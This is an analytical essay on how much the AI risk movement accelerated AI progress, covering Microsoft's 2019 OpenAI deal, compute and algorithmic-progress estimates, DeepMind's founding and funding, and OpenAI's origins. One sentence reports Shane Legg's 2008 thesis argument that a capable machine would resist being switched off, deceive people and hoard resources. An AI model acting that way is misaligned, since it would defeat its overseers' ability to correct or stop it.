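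Ng doubted that this would be enough. In a *New York Times* interview quoted in History of Information's *A Large Scale Neural Network Connecting 16,000 Computers*, he said it would be fantastic if they only had to run current algorithms bigger, but his gut feeling was that they still didn't have the right algorithm. Given that belief, it made sense to spread the money over many projects. Google spent heavily on chips, but search, advertising, speech and translation all used them, and each use helped to justify the cost. Neither Lewis-Kraus nor Google's own histories describe a plan to put a large part of the budget into one ever larger model. Google could have afforded such a plan and may have come to one later without any outside push, but we can't tell when from its spending up to 2016.

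### Microsoft's billion dollars

Microsoft's record is more revealing because lawsuits have made its private emails public. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his staff whether anyone had invited the company to take part and noticed that Amazon's cloud business was among the donors. The technology news site GeekWire found the message among more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Microsoft rented out computers through its cloud service, Azure, and wanted well-known customers. In 2016 it won OpenAI from Amazon with an offer of $50 million in computing over three years.

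Microsoft turned down OpenAI's next request. In 2017 OpenAI wanted to train a program to beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2, and Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with the latest graphics chips. Sherwood News (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted discounts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, thought the publicity would be useful but called the cost a "non-starter". Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough towards general AI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as a source of interchangeable chips. OpenAI did the work on Google's computers instead.

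By 12 June 2019 Scott had changed his mind. That day he sent Nadella and Bill Gates a long email, which Nadella forwarded to the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted the deal with OpenAI. The email, Nadella and Scott (2019), *Thoughts on OpenAI*, was released in the US government's antitrust case against Google, with large parts blacked out. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, describes how it became public.

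Scott admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss the leading labs while they were competing over games. He changed his view when they used the same computers and software to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. His main example was BERT, whose design Google had published. Microsoft still needed about six months to train the 340-million-weight version, because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft began, so by the time Microsoft caught up, Google had had a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones.

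Scott could see the results in Google's products. Models like BERT had just raised Google's search engine by 10 percentage points on one of the question-answering measures that Microsoft tracked, and Gmail's automatic sentence completion was becoming "scarily good". Microsoft had very able people in its search, vision and speech teams, but only a few people on each team worked on the core of deep learning, and their ambitions had been limited. Even with more resources, they would need time to learn how to train at scale. Scott judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

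That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion. GeekWire reported on their memo when Scott testified in May 2026. Scott told the board that building an AI programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky, since Microsoft lacked the experience and the people. He also wanted a customer whose demands would force Azure to improve, as the demands of Google's own researchers had improved its data centres. Gates preferred that Microsoft do the work itself. Nadella and Scott overruled him because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Microsoft announced the investment in July, and in return it got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's computing and a licence to sell its technology. Hood expected the real profit to come from Azure.

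Rivalry with Google clearly prompted Microsoft to invest. All the hard evidence in the readable parts of Scott's email concerns Google's BERT, search results, Gmail and the infrastructure behind them. None of these depended on OpenAI's existence, so Microsoft would probably have been alarmed in 2019 anyway.

But Scott also wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain interested him because of "the scale of their ambition", which he thought was driving the design of everything from chips to software. People worried about AI had helped to start two of those three labs. Scott was partly wrong about the chips, since Google built the first TPU because of the forecast about voice search. The labs' ambition may well have driven the size of their models, though, and he clearly thought that Microsoft's own teams had aimed too low.

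Without OpenAI, Microsoft would have had to follow Gates's advice or find another partner. If "multiple years" is taken literally, Microsoft on its own would not have matched Google's 2019 scale until 2021 or later. But Scott was arguing for a deal, so he had a reason to make the gap sound large, and Microsoft was frightened and had the money to hire quickly. The field as a whole would also have been delayed less than Microsoft, because Google was already ahead and would have carried on. How much less depends on whether Google would have built much larger language models without OpenAI to compete with.

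## How much came from cheaper chips and how much from bigger budgets?

Bigger budgets explain most of the growth in the computing used to train leading AI models, including about three-quarters of the growth since 2020. Cheaper chips explain the rest. Chip prices would have fallen regardless of what people believed about AI, but budgets depended on those beliefs. Nvidia was improving its graphics chips for gamers before it released CUDA, and any laboratory could buy them. But nobody spends $10 million training a single model without expecting something from it. If the AI risk movement sped up progress by persuading people to train larger models, most of the effect should be in the budgets.

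Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI labs' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. Investors can have these expectations for purely commercial reasons, without believing that AI is dangerous. The growth in budgets is therefore only an upper limit on what the movement could have changed through spending.

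### Effective compute

A model can get better because a dollar buys more computing, because its developer spends more dollars, or because a better method gets more out of the same computing. Researchers multiply the three together and call the result effective compute:

effective compute = price-performance × spending × algorithmic progress

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Spending is the cost of the training run, which counts hardware only for the share of its working life that the run uses, so running the same chips for twice as long counts as twice the spending. Together they determine training compute. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so a method that needs half as much compute doubles this term. If a company buys chips with twice the price-performance, spends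 three times as much and adopts that method, its effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

Yearly growth rates multiply in the same way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, uses growth rates of 1.5× a year for chips, 2.5× for spending and 3× for algorithms, and rounds their product down to 10×. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so we can calculate each factor's share of the growth.

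### Chips and budgets since 2010

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 finding by Sevilla and colleagues that training compute had doubled about every six months, or grown about 4× a year, since the start of deep learning. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks models and chips, estimates in its 2026 chart collection, *Trends in AI*, that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

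This growth began several years before OpenAI existed. It was cheap at first, since a group that had trained a network on two gaming cards could buy twenty for about $10,000. Later doublings cost millions and then hundreds of millions, so the early trend is poor evidence that companies would have kept it up without a new reason.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. Epoch AI now gives 3.5× a year, without an interval. A chart that Dror Poleg draws from Epoch's data shows only a tenfold rise between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about 2× a year. The cost data cover only some models, so the true figure could be higher. Part of the rise comes from longer training runs, whose length has grown about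 1.4× a year according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023 by what buyers paid for them. Computing power per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. An older and widely repeated estimate, which appears in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is lower, at about 30% a year.

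| | Longer-run trend | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4× a year | 5× a year |
| Cost of a frontier run | 2.4× a year | 3.5× a year |
| Computing per dollar | 1.7× a year (4 ÷ 2.4) | 1.49× a year |
| Share of compute growth due to budgets | 63% | 76% |

The recent figures fit together well, since 1.49 × 3.5 ≈ 5.2, but the older ones fit less well. If compute grew 4× a year while its cost grew only 2.4×, each dollar must have bought about 1.7× as much computing as the year before, well above the 1.3× figure. One likely reason is that AI developers moved to chips and number formats made for neural networks, which improved faster than graphics cards in general. The estimates also cover different models and years. Most of them come from Epoch AI and its staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

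### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than chips or money. Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose performance on standard collections of text was known. They started from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data:

error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow steadily with the date of publication, and looked for the growth rates that best fitted real models. If a 2022 model does better than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, they count the difference as algorithmic progress.

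Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7× a year. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from about 6.3× down to 1.8× a year. Over nine years, the central rate compounds to about 7,400×. Their own extrapolation for 2014 to 2023 is higher, at roughly 22,000×, because it pools estimates from their ten best-fitting formulas, some of which give faster progress. Physical compute grew about a million times over the same period.

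Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of 22,000× directly, because nobody in 2014 had trained a language model with anything like the compute of 2023. They also assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho later conceded, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that this assumption means the true growth might be up to nine times slower. Yet his best guess in early 2026 was faster, at 10× a year, because he also counted improvements made after the first phase of training. He gave an 80% interval of 2× to 50× and said his guess might change from day to day.

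Other methods give similarly scattered results. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked at running models instead of training them, and found that the price of reaching a fixed test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For freely downloadable models, better algorithms account for about 3× of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared earlier models with later ones that matched them using less compute. It estimates gains of 2× to 400× a year but warns that the method is quite unreliable.

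### What if the money had come two years late?

Suppose that spending on frontier models had followed the same path but two years later, perhaps because the first company willing to bet heavily on one model had never existed. Chips and algorithms improve on schedule. Spending grows 3.5× a year, so at any date it is 3.5², or about 12 times, lower than it really was. But effective compute as a whole grows by 1.49 × 3.5 × 2.7 ≈ 14 times a year, so the world needs a little less than a year to make up the shortfall. With natural logarithms of 0.40 for chips, 1.25 for spending and 0.99 for algorithms, the calculation is

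delay = 2 × 1.25 ÷ (0.40 + 1.25 + 0.99) ≈ 0.95 years

If algorithmic progress needs the large training runs and also slips by two years, the delay is much longer:

delay = 2 × (1.25 + 0.99) ÷ (0.40 + 1.25 + 0.99) ≈ 1.7 years

There is also a case in between. Researchers may invent the methods on time, but the methods may pay off only as training runs get larger. Effective compute then depends on training compute alone, and cheaper chips still make up for some of the missing money:

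delay = 2 × 1.25 ÷ (0.40 + 1.25) ≈ 1.5 years

| If spending is two years late and … | Delay at the longer-run rates | Delay at the recent rates |
|---|---|---|
| algorithms improve on schedule | 0.7 years | 0.9 years |
| algorithmic gains depend on the size of the runs | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |
| algorithms are two years late too | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |

The table assumes that the money came two years late, a figure chosen only to show the method. The delay in progress is proportional to how late the money is, so spending that came one year late would halve every figure in the table.

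The speed of algorithmic progress is very uncertain, but the delay depends more on whether that progress relies on large training runs. At the recent rates for chips and spending, the first delay is 1.1 years at the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval for algorithmic progress and 0.7 years at the fast end. If algorithmic progress slows too, the delay is between 1.6 and 1.8 years across the whole interval.

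The calculation also assumes that capability follows effective compute. This is a reasonable approximation for predicting text, but Ho and colleagues left out later improvements such as RLHF, which make chatbots much more useful. The calculation further assumes no catch-up, so spending that starts late never grows faster than the original spending did.

The third assumption, that growth rates were constant, is doubtful for the years that matter most. Ho and colleagues describe a sharp rise in training compute around 2018 and 2019, followed by a return to the earlier growth rate, and they connect the rise with the new emphasis on scaling language models after GPT-2. A sudden jump could have brought some milestones forward by more than the average rates imply. But the lasting effect would be small if another company would soon have made the same jump.

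In the extreme case, if spending on frontier runs had never grown, cheaper chips and better algorithms would have raised effective compute by about 4× a year at the recent rates. Ten years of progress would have taken about 19 years at those rates, or 16 at the longer-run rates. It would have taken longer still if algorithmic gains depend on scale.

### Do better algorithms need bigger training runs?

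Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time. Most made less than a twofold difference to the compute needed. Together, the tested improvements gave a gain of only 7.9×, including the switch from the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×, so the improvements partly duplicated each other. Even after adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100× for small models.

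They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, from about 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 29 million. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and when Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the compute used for notable 2023 models, the total gain from all sources was 3,360×. Two changes accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The larger was the transformer, and the other was DeepMind's 2022 correction to OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between more weights and more text.

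If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions was the effect of one, the transformer, introduced in 2017, whose benefits grew as training runs got larger. Google developed it for translation, so it would probably have appeared at about the same time without the AI risk movement. But much of its benefit would not have come until somebody paid for large runs.

The main weakness is that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to runs roughly 100,000 times larger than their largest LSTM experiments. The two changes kept their majority share when the team varied the difference between the two trends by 25%, but a trend could still bend at larger sizes. The team also didn't test improvements in training data, which may have contributed a lot. Ho pointed out in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better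 data explained this more easily than scale.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether extra compute had become more valuable over time, as it should have if new methods worked best at large scale. All the estimates suggested that it had, but none was statistically significant. This is only mild evidence against Gundlach and colleagues, because the comparison starts in late 2022, after both of the big changes they identified. Ho and colleagues' older data can't settle the question either, because formulas in which the value of compute changes over time fitted almost as well as the one they chose.

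Cunningham and colleagues raise a different possibility, that researchers found methods suited to large runs because budgets were growing and gave them little reason to look for others. With less money, they might have worked harder on getting more out of small runs, as university labs do today. Those improvements would have made up for some of the lost progress, and the delay would be shorter than in the two lower rows of the table.

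Later funding could also have slowed algorithmic progress more directly, by leaving researchers with fewer chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments and other work. Some compute savings also require someone to pay for a large model first. DistilBERT, a small model, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute, but it was trained to imitate BERT.

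Algorithmic progress seems to depend only partly on scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, finds progress of about 1.6× a year with model size and data held fixed, and that part could have continued on smaller budgets. If spending had been two years late, a delay of 1 to 1.5 years is therefore more plausible than one of 0.7 or 1.7 years. This estimate is a judgement, and better experiments at large scale could change it.

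### Did demand for AI improve the chips?

Up to 2012, improvements in chips depended little on AI spending because games paid for the hardware. They depended more on it later. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes the gains partly to better manufacturing, which benefits all kinds of chips, and partly to designs made specifically for AI. Those designs use grids of multipliers and shorter number formats, much as Google's TPU does.

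Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016, after inflation, but it has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Nvidia would have had less reason to design such a chip for a small market. But Google began its TPU because of a forecast about voice search, so some of the demand for AI chips had nothing to do with large language models.

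Demand also kept prices up. Epoch AI found that price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, when companies were rushing to buy chips after ChatGPT. It then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. Nvidia charges a high margin on its chips. Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, though this comparison favors Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturers, not a market price. With less demand, buyers might have paid less for older designs but waited longer for new ones.

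Even if all the improvement in chips had depended on AI budgets, making the chips two years late as well would add only 2 × 0.40 ÷ 2.64 ≈ 0.3 years, or less than four months, to the worked example. The real figure must be smaller, because chip manufacturing also kept improving for phones, games and ordinary data centres.

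## Did DeepMind depend on people worried about AI?

DeepMind got an important introduction from the AI risk movement, but very little money. Without the movement, DeepMind would probably have started about a year later, and its famous results in games might have come one to three years later. The direct effect on language models was much smaller, because DeepMind started working on them late.

### Where the idea came from

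Demis Hassabis wanted to build thinking machines long before he had anything to do with the movement. On a trip to Japan in 1997, he told a board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player, according to Hodson's article *DeepMind and Google* in the magazine *1843*. The man who taught him Go at Cambridge remembered that Hassabis already had a plan at 20 for what he needed to do before he could work on AI. Hassabis ran a games studio until 2005, then took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how the brain acquires and keeps concepts. *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's largely admiring biography, draws on more than thirty hours of interviews with Hassabis. Mallaby says he never belonged to the "Singularity" crowd, the futurists who expected machines to improve themselves at explosive speed.

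Shane Legg was much closer to that group. His 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, ends by warning that a sufficiently capable machine, whatever its goal, would have reason to stop people from switching it off, deceive them, and gather far more resources than the task needed. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his "number one risk for this century". He and Hassabis met in 2009 at University College London, and Millicosm's *Book Review* of Mallaby describes him as Hassabis's link to Yudkowsky and other people who took superintelligence seriously. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, came from outside computing. He had co-founded a telephone helpline for young Muslims and cared most about health and fairness.

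Legg's fear didn't put him off building AGI, and it may even have made him keener to be among the first. But even without the movement's writings, he would probably have wanted to build AGI, given his training under Hutter. Hassabis almost certainly would have too, though he might have found it harder to recruit a partner, since in 2009 most computer scientists treated talk of AGI with scepticism or pity.

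### One minute with Peter Thiel

The founders also needed an investor, and the movement made more difference there. Thiel helped fund the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's yearly conference. Hodson reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that his talk there in August 2010, on a neuroscience approach to AGI, was mostly a pretext to get one minute with Thiel. Hassabis had found out that Thiel played chess as a junior, so he used the minute to talk about how the bishop and the knight are worth about the same but move very differently. Thiel was intrigued and agreed to a proper meeting. Within months he had put in £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised in its first round.

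According to Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Yudkowsky and Soares also say the introduction happened at a conference. This fits well enough with the story about the chess talk, since an introduction would have given Hassabis only a brief conversation with Thiel, and the chess talk explains why Thiel wanted a longer one.

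Hassabis put a year of effort into one minute with Thiel, which suggests that he saw few other investors worth the trouble. Even Thiel had doubts about the location, and compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia, according to the AI Book Review newsletter's *Book Review*. Investors less interested in AGI would presumably have been harder to convince.

On the other hand, £2 million is a small sum, and Hassabis had a fallback plan to fund the company's research by making games. Any wait for a backer would also have ended by late 2012, when companies were bidding for Hinton's group and neural network researchers could find rich backers, even ones who cared little about AGI. Missing the Summit would therefore have delayed DeepMind by between nothing and about two and a half years. About one year is a reasonable guess, but it depends on a judgement of how persistent Hassabis was,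 because there is no record of other offers in 2010.

### Whose money was it?

Thiel, who provided 70% of DeepMind's first funding round, wanted AI sooner and did not invest out of fear of it. In a talk at the 2009 Summit, he said his biggest worry was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to escape economic decline.

Jaan Tallinn, often named alongside Thiel as one of DeepMind's original funders, has said that he took no part in the first round. His fund invested only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, worth about $6 million at a sale price of around $600 million. Elon Musk, who did fear AI, also owned only a small share. If the movement's money alone had been missing, it would have made little difference to DeepMind at the start, and the company would have had to find a few million dollars elsewhere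 later.

Losing Thiel's support was more serious. By late 2012 he reportedly found further investment too expensive and AI too mainstream. In 2013 DeepMind tried to raise $65 million in a third round led by Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. The firm's partners backed out of leading it, and the round raised just over $25 million. Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, put in $13.6 million, and Founders Fund still contributed $9.2 million. The other investors, including Tallinn, must have put in only two or three million dollars in total.

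Thiel's patience was still hard to replace in 2013, at least among professional investors. Horizons was glad to take his place, but DeepMind still got less than half of what it wanted. Neural networks had become mainstream as a way to improve search and speech recognition, but DeepMind had about fifty researchers, no product, no revenue and a goal that might take decades. A venture capital fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years. The big technology companies could afford to buy DeepMind outright, and they had already bid tens of millions of dollars for Hinton's three-person company in an auction where DeepMind also bid.

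### The sale to Google

Millicosm says Musk brought DeepMind to Google's attention by boasting about his stake to Larry Page. At Musk's birthday party in the autumn of 2013, Page asked Hassabis why he would spend the best part of his career building up computing power that Google already had. Facebook also made an offer. Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, noticed that Zuckerberg was as excited about virtual reality and 3D printing as about AI, and decided that Zuckerberg didn't understand why AI mattered more. Google announced the purchase on 26 January 2014. Reports of the price range from $400 million to $650 million, the figure Mallaby gives.

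The founders' worries about AI shaped the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google. They asked for an ethics and safety board, a ban on military uses, and the freedom to stay in London and choose their own research. According to Hodson, both sides signed an agreement that put any AGI DeepMind built under the board's control. In Mallaby's account the board met only once, so it probably didn't slow anything down. The freedom to choose research mattered much more, because it let Hassabis keep most of the lab from working on language models for years.

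Hodson and Mallaby disagree about whether DeepMind had to sell. Hodson, who relied mostly on anonymous sources, says it had plenty of cash and could have supported itself by making games. Mallaby describes a company in serious trouble after the failed funding round. DeepMind's later financial accounts support Mallaby's version. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million, several times what all its investors had put in before the sale. A games business probably couldn't have covered that loss.

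The movement contributed almost nothing to this later funding. If Google had not bought DeepMind, Facebook very likely would have, and the research would have continued under a rich owner, though perhaps with less freedom. Musk's failed attempt to keep the company away from Page matters more to the founding of OpenAI than to DeepMind's funding.

### Learning to play Atari

The result that made DeepMind famous among researchers was a program that learned to play old Atari video games. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually learns which actions pay off. The program saw only the pixels on the screen and the score. Its neural network looked at the screen and predicted, for each possible move of the joystick, how many points would follow in the long run. Usually the program made the move with the highest prediction, then used what happened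 next to correct the network:

target = points just scored + γ × highest prediction for the next screen

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes later points count for less than immediate ones. Training moves the network's prediction for the chosen action closer to the target. If an action scores nothing but leads to a screen from which points usually follow, its prediction also rises, so earlier actions get credit for the later points they make possible.

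Earlier attempts to combine neural networks with reinforcement learning had often become unstable. One reason is that successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so the network would adjust to the last few seconds and overwrite what it had already learned. DeepMind's team stored past moments in a large memory and trained on random samples from it, a technique called experience replay. In December 2013 they reported results on seven games, using the same network design and settings for all seven. The program beat earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall.

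The program's skill was narrow. Hodson points out that it would have failed at Breakout if someone had moved the paddle even slightly higher on the screen.

Other groups had already developed most of what went into DeepMind's Atari program. Long-Ji Lin described experience replay in 1992, and in the same year Gerald Tesauro at IBM was training a neural network to play backgammon by having it play itself. Researchers at the University of Alberta had turned the Atari games into a public test for learning programs before DeepMind published. Volodymyr Mnih, who led the DeepMind work, had studied reinforcement learning in Alberta and neural networks under Hinton in Toronto. Few people knew both fields, so it might have taken a while for someone else to combine them, but after AlexNet it was an obvious thing to try. Without DeepMind, a delay of one or two years seems plausible.

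### AlphaGo and its rivals

Go is too complicated for a computer to search every line of play. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. AlphaGo, which DeepMind described in January 2016, used neural networks to narrow the search. One network, trained on games between strong human players, identified promising moves. A second network, trained on games that the program played against itself, estimated who would win from a given position. The search explored the promising moves several turns ahead and evaluated the resulting positions using the second network and quick simulated games.

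The first part was easy to replace. In December 2014, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey at the University of Edinburgh released a network that correctly predicted expert Go players' moves 44% of the time. Without looking ahead, it consistently beat GNU Go, an older program, and won some games against a stronger one called Fuego. A team from the University of Toronto, Google Brain and DeepMind, including Ilya Sutskever, had reached the same idea and released a stronger network less than two weeks later.

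Facebook also had a Go program, called Darkforest. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu trained its network to predict several moves ahead, and later added a search. Amateur Go players have kyu grades, which count down to 1 as they improve, followed by dan grades, which count up. Professionals have separate dan grades and are far stronger.

| Program | Date | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey's network | December 2014 | about 4 to 5 kyu (Tian and Zhu's estimate) |
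| Darkforest, network only | November 2015 | 3 dan amateur |
| Darkforest with search | early 2016 | 5 dan amateur |
| AlphaGo | October 2015 | beat Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, 5–0 |
| AlphaGo | March 2016 | beat Lee Sedol, a 9 dan professional, 4–1 |

Darkforest with search was about as good as the best older programs, but AlphaGo was much stronger, winning 494 of 495 games against other leading programs. Part of the difference was effort. The AlphaGo paper had twenty authors while Facebook's had two, and the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui ran on 176 graphics chips. The other important difference was that AlphaGo had a network to evaluate positions, which Darkforest lacked.

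Hodson writes that AlphaGo's victory came a decade earlier than experts had predicted. Many of those forecasts assumed the older kind of program, so they don't show that the victory would have come ten years later without DeepMind. Once neural networks could suggest good moves, training one to judge positions was a natural next step, and Tesauro's backgammon program had already learned to do that in a simpler game. Facebook was also interested in Go and had the computers to work on it.

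The speed with which AlphaGo was copied also suggests that another group would soon have built a similar program without DeepMind. In November 2016, ten months after DeepMind published its method, a Japanese program called DeepZenGo won one game out of three against Cho Chikun, a former champion. Its makers could copy the published design, so a group without it would have needed longer than ten months. Without DeepMind, a program that could beat a top professional would probably have come one to three years after AlphaGo did. This estimate is a judgement, and the delay would have been longer if no rival had been willing to assign twenty people to a board game.

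### Talent and the late turn to language

Hodson thinks DeepMind's greatest accomplishment may have been to hire the brightest researchers early and keep them. Many came from Europe, where the big American companies recruited less. Without DeepMind, some would have joined Google Brain or Facebook, and others would have stayed longer in universities, with less computing power. DeepMind added most to the field by hiring those who would have stayed in universities. For the others, it changed their research topic and their employer, though Google owned DeepMind from 2014 anyway.

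DeepMind must also have made the next AI lab easier to fund, because its first investors made a return of 5,000% from a company that had never sold a product. AlphaGo brought AI to an audience of 280 million and influenced Chinese policy. But games did not impress every potential funder. Kevin Scott of Microsoft, for example, was dismissive of the leading labs at first.

DeepMind contributed less to language models, for its size, than to other areas. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as engineering, all brute force and no intelligence, and reviewers of his book conclude that DeepMind underrated scaling around 2019. Millicosm says language models were never as central to strategy at Google and DeepMind as at OpenAI. Hassabis bet instead on weather prediction, theorem proving and other projects, which Millicosm considers reasonable even though the bets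 have not succeeded. Millicosm does blame him for failing to convince the rest of DeepMind and Google that superintelligence was coming. The AI Book Review newsletter also describes DeepMind as a latecomer, but one that has caught up. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, instead put Google's models about six months behind the best on coding when Hassabis left the top job in August 2026.

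These verdicts are made in hindsight. In 2019 it was far from obvious that larger language models would beat the alternatives, and DeepMind's wider search also produced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind made one large contribution to language models in 2022, when it corrected OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between more weights and more text. Its researchers trained over 400 models and found that weights and text should grow at the same rate. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion and had used about the same compute. But by then several companies were paying for very expensive training runs, which gave them good reason to check the rule, so another lab would probably have found the mistake within a year or two.

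DeepMind may even have slowed progress on language models slightly before 2020, because it had some of the world's best researchers working on other things. If it had never existed and they had gone to Google Brain, a few of them might have joined the work on translation and the transformer. DeepMind's direct contribution therefore probably brought a chatbot like ChatGPT forward by a few months at most, and could have delayed it.

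## Would OpenAI have been founded without fear of AI?

Fear of AI was one of the main reasons Sam Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI, and without it they probably would not have done so in 2015. It also helped them raise money and hire researchers, some of whom could have earned far more elsewhere. But several of the best had jobs at Google or offers from DeepMind and Facebook. Without OpenAI, the field would have had one fewer independent laboratory, but most of that laboratory's researchers would still have worked in the field.

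### What the founders wrote in 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology, and thought he could hire many of the top fifty researchers. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages, which Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts made public.

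Altman's question is fairly strong evidence of fear, because people seldom ask whether they can stop a technology unless they think it is dangerous. He asked it in private, years before he and Musk fell out. But he was writing to Musk, who was very rich and known to fear AI, and he wanted Musk's help.

The plan Altman sent Musk in June combined fear of AI with the ambition to build it. The mission was to "create the first general AI" and use it to give individuals more power, with safety as a "first-class requirement". Altman proposed a governing group of five: Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Musk agreed to everything.

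By then both men knew the movement's arguments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI Email Archives* writes that both had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and that each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Altman recommended the book on his blog that February, in a post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In January Musk had attended a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, run by the Future of Life Institute, and had given the institute, which is part of the movement, $10 million for safety research. Altman and Musk mention neither the book nor the conference in their emails of May and June, so it is hard to say how much either contributed. Musk had also been worried about DeepMind since before Google bought it.

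The founders accepted the movement's warning about AI but planned to spread the technology as widely as possible, which some people in the movement thought would make it more dangerous. In January 2016 someone sent Musk an essay by Scott Alexander that made this argument. Ilya Sutskever answered that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as it came closer to building powerful AI, and that openness helped with recruitment in the meantime. So the movement's writings could help start a lab that many of the people who wrote them would not have recommended.

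### Musk and Altman in court

Musk testified to a jury on 28 April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, once called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk dated the conversation to 2015, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said that would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on an open-source nonprofit.

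This testimony is weaker evidence than the emails. Musk gave it eleven years after the event, in a lawsuit that depended on OpenAI having begun as a charity. He also told the court that he came up with the idea for OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's email of May 2015 and Musk's lukewarm reply.

Musk's messages from before the quarrel are more convincing. In February 2016 he wrote to Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. That April he told an aide that the founders had created OpenAI because no one company or person should control AI.

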